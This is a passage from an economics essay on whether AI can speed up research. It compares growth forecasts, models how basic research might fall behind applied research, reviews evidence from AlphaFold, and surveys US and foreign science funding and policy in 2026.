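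To achieve a century of progress in a decade, AI would also have to multiply laboratories and instruments, or make them much less necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead into an industrial explosion, which would help supply both. Like Benjamin Jones, they expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

### Assumptions and measurements

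The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how well plentiful work can make up for scarce work and how quickly AI will take over tasks.

| Forecast | How well plentiful work makes up for scarce work | Speed of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Well in the basic condition | All software research and 5% of other work | Singularity within six years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Well enough for AI labour to drive most research | AI labour keeps growing far faster than human labour | A century of progress in under ten years |
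| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Poorly (elasticity of 0.3) | Like the computer industry | Growth near 10% by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Poorly (elasticity of 0.3) | Like US business since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Trammell's product models, with sharp limits on research per product | Extra researchers add little to existing products | Complete | Growth keeps rising, perhaps slowly |

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has already started to sustain its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Holding the computing used for training fixed, they multiplied three quantities:

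- How much algorithms improve when research effort rises. The researchers put this at 1, which matches Davidson and colleagues' β of 1 for software.
- How much a model's score improves when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate this at about 6.5.
- How much research effort rises when the score goes up by one point.

The product is above 1 if each point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

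To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

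Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be getting stronger. They consider the fourfold estimate too high, so the true figure would be below 9%. But an average since early 2025 understates the latest gains if each new point is worth more than the last. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

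The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, as one of the estimates suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and AI research would already have passed it. The calculation also leaves out extra spending and better chips, which provide most of the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' condition. It is reasonable evidence that better software alone was not yet causing a self-sustaining acceleration, but much weaker evidence about the wider economy.

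There is even less evidence on substitution within AI research. One study tried to estimate how well researchers can replace the computing used for experiments, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If doubling either alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, weak links would be a serious constraint even in software.

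An acceleration in AI research might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, which are easy to test, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of acceleration to come first, bringing breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly. They also cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

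## What happens if basic research falls behind applied research

Most growth models treat research as a single activity, so they cannot show what would happen if high interest rates and quick profits drew money into applied research while basic research continued at its old pace. Applied researchers might soon run out of scientific knowledge to use, or the existing knowledge might last for generations.

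### A model in which basic knowledge sets a ceiling

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the stock of basic knowledge sets a ceiling, K, on how far technology, A, can advance. Nineteenth-century engineers could have improved the telegraph forever without arriving at the computer chip, because nobody yet understood how electrons behave in solids. Applied research moves technology towards the ceiling and slows down as it gets closer:

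growth rate of A = a × (1 − A/K)

The parameter a is the speed of applied research when almost all basic knowledge is still unused. If the ceiling K grows by 2% a year and a is 4% a year, technology settles at half of K and grows with it at 2% a year.

Now suppose that AI makes applied research ten times as fast, so that a is 40%. Growth jumps to 20% a year, but it falls to 6.5% after five years and 2.75% after ten, and eventually returns to its original 2%. Technology is then at 95% of the ceiling instead of 50%, which makes it 1.9 times as advanced as it would have been. Another tenfold speed-up would raise the level of technology by only about 5%.

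The result is worse if the money for applied research comes from the basic research budget. If the ceiling then rises by only 1% a year, the boom looks much the same at first, but long-run growth is 1%. After about 67 years, technology would be less advanced than if the country had never sped up applied research. At a growth-adjusted discount rate (r − g) of 12%, losses that far away have almost no present value, so a funder could divert the money without miscalculating.

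### What changes without a strict ceiling

Few real limits are this strict. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory to explain them in 1824. Applied research can therefore raise the limit by giving scientists new problems and instruments. Engineers can also go beyond what science explains, although progress may get harder the further they go.

Suppose applied research also helps raise the ceiling, so that each 1% improvement in technology raises it by 0.5%, and basic research raises it by another 1% a year. Speeding up applied research tenfold then makes technology 3.6 times as advanced in the long run as it would otherwise have been, but growth still returns to 2% a year.

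The ceiling disappears if the growth rate of A is a × K/A. Applied research then slows by half each time technology doubles relative to basic knowledge, but it never stops. If growth starts at 2%, a tenfold speed-up eventually makes technology ten times as advanced, and growth is still about 3% after 50 years.

| | Growth after 10 years | Eventual gain in technology | Long-run growth | Long-run growth if a keeps rising by 3% a year |
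|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ceiling | 2.75% | 1.9-fold | 2% | 2% |
| Ceiling that rises with technology | 6.5% | 3.6-fold | 2% | 2% |
| No ceiling | 7.6% | 10-fold | 2% | 5% |

The last column matters most for automated research, because spending on such research could keep growing with the economy. If there is a ceiling, additional applied effort eventually achieves almost nothing, but without one, enough applied effort can make up for slow basic research indefinitely.

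### Growth models with two kinds of research

*Hierarchical Growth* (Gersbach, Sorger and Amon, 2010) models an economy in which the government pays basic researchers to produce ideas and private applied researchers turn each idea into a design for one new product. The number of products cannot exceed the number of ideas, so growth ends if the government permanently stops basic research. Each kind of research also makes the other more productive.

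The best policy depends on how many ideas companies have yet to turn into products. If none are left, subsidies for applied research don't raise growth, and only more basic research can. Those subsidies do help when many ideas are still unused. Too much basic research can reduce growth, because it takes people away from applied work.

To match the model to the United States, Gersbach and colleagues put 1.7% of the workforce in basic research and set growth in output per person at 1.8% a year. In this version, companies have turned about 36% of ideas into products, and an idea takes about 11 years on average to become one. More basic research raises growth even though many ideas are unused, because a larger stock of ideas makes applied researchers more productive.

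Under the same equations, AI that sped up only applied research could raise growth from 1.8% to at most 3.4% a year without more basic researchers. Growth would reach that limit if companies used every idea as soon as it appeared. The gain would be permanent, unlike the one in the ceiling model, because new products help scientists produce ideas faster.

Both growth rates depend on the doubtful assumption that ideas never get harder to find, which lets a fixed number of basic researchers sustain growth forever. The model also requires almost 17% of the workforce to do applied research, while the share in official statistics is about 2.5%. Gersbach and colleagues reply that official figures leave out many people who do research, but that may not explain such a large gap.

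Suen (2013), in *Research Policy and U.S. Economic Growth*, reached a similar conclusion with a model matched to the US economy from 1953 to 2009. In that model, government spending on basic research raises growth, while subsidies for companies' research do not.

A single country can escape the limit for a while by using other countries' science, but the world as a whole cannot. In 2006, basic research made up about 5% of China's R&D and 19% of America's, and China's economy was growing much faster. Gersbach, Schneider and Schneller (2010), in *Optimal Mix of Applied and Basic Research, Distance to Frontier, and Openness*, find that the case for public basic research gets stronger as a country approaches the technological frontier.

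### How closely inventions depend on science

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the link between science and invention in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by tracing citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. About 61% of patents connected back to a paper, either directly or through citations to earlier patents. Of the papers that other researchers had cited, 80% connected forward to at least one patent. The links were usually indirect, running through two to four citations in either direction.

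Patents that cited papers directly also tended to have more influence on later patents. Patents linked to the weakest science are worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science, while those linked to the best science are worth about twice as much.

These figures are strong evidence that science is useful to inventors, but weaker evidence that they need it. A chain of four citations may include a paper that made no difference to the invention. But citations in patents mainly serve a legal purpose, and inventors often rely on science without citing it. An engineer who uses Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electromagnetism, has no reason to cite Maxwell. The citations also cannot show how long invention would continue if new papers appeared more slowly, since inventors could draw on older ones.

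### How far existing knowledge could go

Martin Weitzman gave a reason for optimism in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to make new ones, which they can then cross again. Possible combinations multiply so quickly that Weitzman expected growth to be limited in the end by people's capacity to develop promising ideas, not by a shortage of ideas.

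Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. A fault in its main mirror blurred its first images, so scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms. Doctors later used the same algorithms in early screening for disease. Neither use required a new discovery about nature.

AI could make such combinations much easier to find. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put Weitzman's idea into a growth model. A researcher with 10 ideas can combine them in 1,024 ways, and one with 20 can combine them in over a million. Almost all of these combinations are useless, and nobody can keep up with all human knowledge, so researchers need help finding relevant ideas and predicting which combinations will work.

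In the model, a researcher can draw on A^φ ideas, where A is the total stock of ideas and φ (phi) is between 0 and 1. If φ is ½, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100, or 20 out of 400. In the version closest to ordinary growth models, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of ways to combine those ideas. When the stock quadruples, each researcher's discoveries only double, so the stock's growth rate halves. This is the familiar pattern of ideas getting harder to find, with β equal to 1 − φ.

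Search tools that give researchers access to more existing knowledge would raise φ and so lower β. AI that predicted useful combinations of ideas well could have a larger effect, because discoveries might then rise faster than the logarithm and growth could eventually become explosive. No experiment has yet measured either effect across a whole field.

The same arithmetic also makes new basic ideas more valuable. An eleventh idea doubles the number of combinations from 1,024 to 2,048, and good search tools would help researchers use the additional combinations. Recombination can also be basic research. For example, Levent Alpöge chose two ideas to combine for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude in November 2026.

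Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that most innovation consists of many small, practical improvements, often made by people producing or using something, and that grand insights contribute much less. If he is right, a shortage of basic research would matter little. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) reports a similar view in the technology industry, where many people believe that valuable inventions come from industrial engineering and from users.

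Factory records give this view some support. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Samuel Hollander studied Du Pont's rayon plants and found that minor technical changes together accounted for most of the cost savings from new technology.

Even so, small improvements can account for most growth and still depend on occasional large ones. If a new material brings 20% of its eventual benefit when it first appears and 80% through later refinements, the refinements provide most of the benefit. But they may run out, and further refinement would then require another new material. Hanson's argument is therefore more convincing about the next few decades than about the next few centuries. Faster applied research would use up the easy refinements sooner.

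### Which way AI pushes research

AI could cause basic research to fall behind if it mainly helps scientists with familiar problems. The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers each year as those who did not, received 4.8 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.4 years sooner.

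To compare the range of topics, the researchers mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects were close together. The typical batch of AI papers covered an area 4.6% narrower than the typical batch of other papers, and this difference appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that people were working on the same popular topic without building on one another's results.

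The main cause seems to be that scientists use AI most where data are already plentiful. A topic's funding and earlier influence don't seem to explain much. Hao and colleagues worry that this draws attention away from foundational questions, such as the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce. They also note that major discoveries have usually followed new ways of observing nature, which better analysis of old data cannot provide.

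The 4.6% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Scientists who choose to use AI may also differ from those who do not, although the career advantages remained in a comparison of people with similar early careers. Most of the data predate large language models, which can work with text and theory as well as large datasets.

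One AI tool, AlphaFold 2, had a more encouraging effect on basic research. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the tool's predictions for hundreds of thousands of protein structures, each of which can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more to determine in the laboratory. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structures were unknown before the release with proteins whose structures were already known, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024.

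Citations suggest that AlphaFold, rather than another event around 2021, drew scientists to neglected proteins. By 2024, papers about the previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers. Research on these proteins increased from a low base, since proteins with known structures had received at least nine times as many papers on average.

Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins did not increase. Hill and Stein think scientists need to understand these proteins better before they can use them as drug targets. This fits a model in which applied research has to wait for basic research. However, drug companies keep many early experiments secret, so the public data may miss some of this work.

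Other studies of AlphaFold disagree about whether it led scientists to study new proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, counted new experimental structures rather than papers. For proteins that AlphaFold could predict fully and confidently, the number of new structures rose by 41%, and follow-up work on already studied proteins rose by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and these structures tended to be more similar to known ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked at structures across the whole field and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

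Papers on neglected proteins can increase while first structures do not, because a biologist with a good prediction may be able to study what a protein does without first determining its structure. But AlphaFold was trained on experimental structures. If scientists produce fewer structures that are unlike any known one, future AI systems will have less training data where it would help most.

### Why better AI could reverse the effect

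Theory suggests the direction may depend on how capable AI is. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) treats questions as points on a line, where nearby questions have similar answers. Scientists answer some, and AI fills the gaps between known answers. If scientists know what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict the effect of 30 mg but not 100 mg.

Scientists in this model want other people to use their results. If AI can fill only very small gaps between known answers, scientists ignore it. If it can fill somewhat larger gaps, they may choose questions closer to existing knowledge than they otherwise would, so that AI can connect the new answers to the old ones. Once AI can fill gaps larger than scientists would have left without it, they choose questions further from existing knowledge. More capable AI could therefore reverse the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found.

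In Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), AI that can fill very large gaps in knowledge encourages scientists to explore questions so far apart that knowledge becomes sparse. This can slow growth when research depends on having many related results nearby, even though AI makes each researcher more productive.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers another way better AI might hold research back. In the paper's model, AI condenses existing knowledge and people use the result to think of new ideas. Condensing reduces information overload, but it also removes details that might have led to a discovery. When people have a moderate amount of condensed knowledge to work with, faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive, because the loss of useful surprises outweighs the effort saved. The paper calls this an "AI trap".

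The economy still grows faster in the trap, because the model's long-run growth rate is proportional to the speed of AI progress, but it needs to put more people into research to do so. The model also assumes that only people can have new ideas, which AI's recent work in mathematics makes hard to accept. If AI can also generate ideas, the research that people never get to read may matter less.

People could also specialise in research that AI does badly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, expect the best human researchers to move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. That would push human effort towards basic research, at least until AI caught up there.

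### Whether a shortage would correct itself

Scarcity normally makes a thing more valuable, and in the strict ceiling model this effect is large. A discovery that raises the ceiling by 1% brings its benefit gradually, as applied researchers make use of it. An invention that raises technology by 1% brings its benefit at once, but the benefit fades because the invention uses up some of the remaining room below the ceiling and so slows later progress. With slow applied research (a = 4%), half of the discovery's benefit takes about 35 years to arrive, and half of the invention's benefit takes equally long to fade. With fast applied research (a = 40%), both take less than two years.

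The table gives each advance's value to society as a share of one year's output, assuming that output rises in proportion to technology.

| | Invention at r − g = 2% | Discovery at r − g = 2% | Invention at r − g = 12% | Discovery at r − g = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow applied research | 25% | 25% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| Fast applied research | 2.5% | 48% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

At the higher rate, an invention is worth six times as much as a discovery if applied research is slow, but only a third as much if it is fast. Fast applied research makes discoveries produce benefits sooner, so their value is discounted much less. It also makes each invention less valuable, because someone else would probably have made it soon. A government that counted everyone's benefits should therefore move money towards basic research as the shortage developed, even at high interest rates, unless discoveries cost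 much more than inventions.

Companies would have a much weaker reason to fund basic research. Suppose a company captures a fifth of the benefit from a discovery and faces a 10% chance of being displaced each year from the start. At r − g = 2% and with fast applied research, the discovery is worth 1.3% of a year's output to the company and 48% to society. Yet a company can profit from an invention that adds little for society by taking customers from a rival. Akcigit and colleagues found that a uniform research subsidy can make this imbalance worse.

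The same problem affects academic laboratories. Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory that determines the structure of a very unusual protein improves the data for every future AI system but receives little of the benefit, so a shortage of such data would not by itself give the laboratory a reason to collect more.

AlphaFold shows that basic research can grow without higher rewards if it becomes cheap enough. Scientists moved towards neglected proteins because its predictions removed an expensive first step in studying them. Automated researchers could also switch from applied to basic questions much faster than people, who may need years of training. Both possibilities are more promising for theoretical work and data analysis than for fields that need new instruments or long experiments.

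A government would also have to recognise the shortage. Growth could slow because applied researchers were running out of basic knowledge, because good companies were failing to take business from bad ones, or because tasks outside research had become the bottleneck. Economists still disagree about which explains the slowdown of the past half-century. In the strict ceiling model, growth falls back close to 2% about ten years after the boom begins. If a government expanded basic research only then, and the new work took 20 years to raise growth, growth would stay near 2% until 30 years after the boom began.

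## Who pays for basic research as AI spreads

How quickly a government could respond to a shortage of basic research depends partly on how much of that research it already funds. The US federal government funded more than 70% of the country's basic research in the 1960s and 1970s. By 2024 its share had fallen to 40%, according to *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering.

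### Where the money comes from

In 2024, the United States spent about $145 billion on basic research, $180 billion on applied research and $668 billion on development, according to estimates in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

| Funder | Share of US basic research, 2024 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 40% | $58 billion |
| Business | 34% | $49 billion |
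| Universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments | 26% | $38 billion |

The split between business and the last group is rough. According to NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), surveys show how much federal money goes to each type of research, but statisticians have to model how other funders' money is divided among the types.

Philanthropy paid for $27 billion, or 21%, of basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024, while the federal government paid for half, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026).

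US spending on basic research nearly doubled between 2010 and 2024, without adjusting for inflation. Spending on development grew faster, so basic research fell from 19% to 15% of total R&D spending. In 2023, some companies changed how they report R&D, which makes the latest figures less comparable with earlier ones.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle forecast about $755 billion in capital spending for 2026, five times what the United States spent on basic research in 2024. Most of that money is for data centres and chips, which can be used for science as well as for serving customers. If the companies gave 1% of it to science, that would be about $7.6 billion, nearly as much as the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of basic research, spent on R&D in 2024.

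China now spends slightly more than the United States on total R&D, adjusted for price differences, but much less on basic research. Basic research made up 6.9% of Chinese R&D in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). That is about $71 billion at adjusted prices, half the American figure. The gap is probably closing. China's basic research spending rose by about 12% in 2025, to nearly 280 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority* (2026) reports that the government plans to increase total R&D by at least 7% a year for five years.

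European figures cover government budgets, so they are not directly comparable. Portugal Global's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years* reports that EU governments budgeted €130 billion for R&D in 2025, or 0.69% of output. About 37% of it supported the general advancement of knowledge through public funding for universities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus nearly doubles R&D funding over the past decade* (2026). That comes to about €49 billion, but universities spend some of this money on applied work, and governments also fund basic research in other ways.

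Public funding was already falling in some countries. The OECD (2026) found that in 2025, government R&D budgets fell by more than 5% after inflation across the nine member countries with comparable data. The US budget fell by 7.9%.

### US science policy in 2026

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that federal research funding would fall in 2027 but that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities.

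The White House's 2027 budget request would cut nondefence R&D by 4% and raise defence R&D by nearly 80%, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants more federal R&D, notes that much of the defence increase would go to development and late-stage testing. The Defense Department's basic research funding would fall by 9%.

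At 2024 spending levels, a 4% cut to nondefence R&D would be about $4 billion. If the agencies also took the $5 billion for AI out of their other nondefence research in a single year, that research would lose about 9% of its funding. The loss would be smaller if they spread the spending over several years or counted existing AI projects toward the $5 billion.

Much of the AI money is for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research through AI. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists scientific AI models, high-value datasets, autonomous laboratories and tools for checking results among the things the government should fund.

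AI might plausibly double research productivity. In Benjamin Jones's bottleneck formula with k at 2, progress per dollar doubles if AI makes the tasks that account for 29% of research spending almost free. Computational fields could reach that point quickly. For US research as a whole, doubling productivity would reverse a long decline, which Bloom and colleagues found to be about 5% a year.

Kratsios set out a broader plan in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to the president published on 21 July 2026. According to *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026), the report recommends that agencies support individual scientists over a few established universities and pay less towards universities' overheads. It also recommends that they fund new kinds of research organisation and try "golden tickets", which let a reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that a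 panel might reject. An accompanying memo on the 2028 budget directs agencies to shift money towards foundational research and favour the physical sciences over the life sciences.

Kratsios blames an "increasingly calcified system" for the rising cost of scientific progress. If he is right, better institutions could raise research productivity without more money. Bureaucracy probably slows university science, but it cannot easily explain why improving computer chips also took ever more researchers, since private companies did most of that work.

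Critics focused on who would get the money. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report* says that the plan would greatly reduce grants to universities and make large investments in industry and nonprofits, and that critics worry about exploratory science. *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations* (Donovan, 2026) objects that the plan favors corporations. Thousands of scientists have opposed a separate proposal to let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Kratsios replied that too few grants support groundbreaking ideas and that NSF would still award them on merit.

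Akcigit and colleagues' model of the French economy supports the shift towards foundational research. But moving public money from universities to companies could undo some of the benefit, depending on the terms. A company that has to publish its findings can produce as many spillovers as a university. If the company can keep its findings secret, the public may pay for research that few people can use.

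Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. Senators had proposed small increases for NSF and NASA science, but the House had not, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. For 2026, the White House had requested 6% less for R&D than the year before (Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026)), but Congress rejected most of the deepest cuts to the science agencies.

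An approved budget does not guarantee that scientists will get the money on time. Rogers (2026), in *America's compact between science and politics is broken*, reports that NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, were making only three-quarters of their usual number of awards. He also describes the end of AXIS, a proposed billion-dollar X-ray telescope. In 2025, NASA lost about a fifth of its staff, including the inventor of the telescope's mirrors, to buyouts and early retirement. Managers then moved engineers to projects the White House wanted to keep. The AXIS team missed its budget target, and NASA dropped the project nearly ten years after planning began.

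### What AI companies pay for

SCSP, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, argues in *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) that the postwar division of labour in research has ended because industry now has the most advanced research tools. Under that arrangement, as SCSP describes it, the federal government funded research, universities made discoveries and industry applied them.

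AI companies do not publish what they spend on basic science. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, according to NCSES, but its survey does not separate spending on improving AI from spending on using AI to study nature. Individual projects can be cheap by the companies' standards. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and other problems would have cost about $15 million at public prices, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

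Investors have also backed companies that specialise in AI for science. In 2025 Periodic Labs started with $300 million to build automated laboratories for physics and chemistry, Lila Sciences raised about $550 million for similar work across several sciences, and Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million to design drugs. These sums together equal about 1% of annual US spending on basic research, and much of the money will pay for applied work. Project Prometheus, a start-up co-led by Jeff Bezos, reportedly began the same year with $6.2 billion, more than four times the other three's combined total. It focuses on engineering and manufacturing, which are closer to products that can be sold.

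These companies have several reasons to pay for foundational work. Isomorphic Labs hopes to earn money from drugs. Periodic Labs wants training data. Its founders argue that AI developers have largely used up the text on the internet, and that laboratories can supply new data, including the results of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. For OpenAI and Anthropic, a famous proof shows what their models can do and brings publicity they might otherwise have to buy.

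Publicity makes the lag between research and its practical use almost irrelevant to the company. A proof in pure mathematics may have no practical use for 60 years, but it can attract customers, investors and staff within days. At a 50% profit margin, $30 million in extra sales would cover a $15 million project, regardless of the interest rate or how little of the proof's eventual benefit the company captures.

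This is a good reason to expect AI companies to keep funding some basic research in a fast-growing economy. But it favours well-known problems whose answers outsiders can quickly check. The hundredth theorem will attract less attention than the first, and a slow study of soil microbes may attract none. The reward also goes mainly to whoever finishes first. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project after hearing a rumour about other people's progress, so some of this spending may bring a discovery forward by weeks instead of producing a new one.

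The companies' motives affect what they publish. A secret proof brings no prestige, so OpenAI and Alpöge published their proofs for others to check. They revealed less about the AI behind the proofs. Commercial drug research is more secretive. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published test results for its newest drug-design system without explaining the method. Companies that run experiments for training data have a similar reason for secrecy, because the data is an advantage only while rivals lack it.

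AI companies also support outside scientists. In 2025, OpenAI announced a $50 million programme for universities and other research institutions. Later that year, the nonprofit foundation that controls the company committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, without giving a timetable. This commitment nearly equals one year of philanthropic support for US universities and nonprofit research organisations. Philanthropy from AI wealth could therefore eventually matter more to basic research than the companies' own projects.

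### What public research has returned

Jones and Summers's estimated return of 67 cents a year for each dollar covers all R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to isolate the return on government research. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, so simply comparing budgets with growth could be misleading. They therefore read the history of US research budgets since the Second World War, picked out changes that politicians had made for other reasons, such as competition with the Soviet Union, and tracked productivity for many years afterwards.

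A study reported by Gerard estimates a return of 140% to 210% on nondefence research, which means an extra dollar of accumulated research raises output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year. The study found no comparably clear gain from defence research.

At that rate, slow research could be worth funding even when interest rates are quite high. Suppose the benefit begins after 20 years and then fades by 10% a year as the knowledge becomes outdated. A dollar of research is then worth $3.40 to $5.20 if r − g is 5%, and $0.58 to $0.87 if it is 12%. If the benefit never fades, the dollar is worth $1.06 to $1.59 even at 12%.

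These estimates combine basic and applied research, and they depend on a few large swings in funding, such as the one during the space race. Many other things affected productivity over the following decades. The estimates also measure past returns, and the best projects may already have funding. But even a return half as large would be very good at today's interest rates.

Studies of particular agencies make the overall finding more believable. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in NIH's rules that gave some fields more money than others with equally promising proposals. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for, the kind of spillover Nelson predicted.

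In the lecture that Gerard summarises, Clancy mentions a study he co-wrote on what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller. He and his colleagues identified the grants with the weakest review scores, which a smaller agency would probably have rejected. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved since 2000 had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants, though only a few had a patent that directly acknowledged such a grant. The result suggests that a government cannot assume it would lose little by cutting the lowest-ranked 40% of projects, although a citation does not prove that a drug needed the research.

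### Why a government can wait longer than a company

A government can profit from a discovery without owning it. Taxes take about a quarter of US output, and so about a quarter of whatever a discovery adds to output, no matter which companies use the discovery. When a rival displaces the first company's product, the rival pays taxes too, so the displacement rate (d) for tax revenue is close to zero.

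At r − g = 2%, the discovery with a 20-year lag and a benefit of $10 billion a year at today's scale would bring in taxes worth about $84 billion today. A company that captured a fifth of the benefit and faced a displacement rate of 10% would value the discovery at $11.2 billion. At r − g = 12%, the taxes would be worth $1.9 billion and the company's share $0.8 billion. A higher r − g narrows the government's advantage because much of that advantage comes from distant decades, after the company has lost its lead.

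Research that returned $5 to society for each dollar spent would bring the government about $1.25 in taxes, more than covering its cost. A government could sensibly fund projects with lower returns too, since citizens keep the other three-quarters of the benefit.

A government can also tie its research budget to the size of the economy. Federal spending on basic research is about 0.2% of US output. If Congress fixed that share, the budget would grow with the economy regardless of interest rates, and at 30% growth it would double about every 2.3 years. If scientists' pay rose as fast as output, the larger budget would employ no more of them, but it would buy a rapidly growing amount of automated research.

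Setting a fixed share for basic research does not make it a good investment. If r − g is 12% because people strongly prefer benefits sooner, the money may do more good elsewhere. A fixed share makes more sense when competition for wealth has pushed rates up, as in Maresca's first model.

Governments with large debts may struggle to keep such a promise. US government debt is about 120% of yearly output, so a permanent rise of one percentage point in interest rates would eventually increase yearly interest payments by as much as 1.2% of output. That is about six times what the federal government spends on basic research. Faster growth would bring in more taxes to help pay the interest, so the worst case is higher rates without faster growth.

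AI could also weaken the tax base by shifting income from workers to owners of capital, whom many countries tax more lightly. If workers earn 60% of all income and pay 30% of their earnings in tax, while owners of capital pay 15%, the government collects 24% of all income. If workers' share of income fell to 20%, the government would collect only 18%, so its share of the benefit from each discovery would fall by a quarter. The government could tax capital more heavily, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their jobs.

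Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.30, a research project has to return at least $1.30 per dollar to be worth funding. This threshold matters little when research returns $5 per dollar, but it would rule out more projects at a high discount rate.

The political problem may be harder. The United States holds five presidential elections in 20 years, and as Gerard notes, a politician who funds basic research is unlikely to get credit for the results in time, while development projects offer quicker successes. Clancy points out that public funding for US science grew out of the Second World War, when radar, the atomic bomb and new medicines showed voters what research could do. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, asked the government for "stability of funds over a period of years", partly so that scientists could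 plan long projects. AI might make stable funding easier to maintain if it produced visible results between elections.

### Comparing the remedies

Policies to support basic research change different quantities in the project-value formula.

| Remedy | What it changes | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | Captured share: the funder counts everyone's benefits | Research far from any product | Officials or reviewers have to choose projects |
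| Subsidies for companies' basic research | Cost | Companies with many possible uses for a finding | Companies may relabel applied work |
| Prizes | Captured share, and the researcher's wait for payment | Goals that people can state and check | Little help with unexpected discoveries |
| Patent terms that start at first sale | Captured share | Products that need long trials | High prices last longer |
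| Public computing and shared laboratories | Cost, and sometimes the lag | Fields short of equipment | Little effect on slow biological processes |
| Public loans at low rates | Discount rate | Projects that will eventually earn money | Taxpayers bear the risk of failure |

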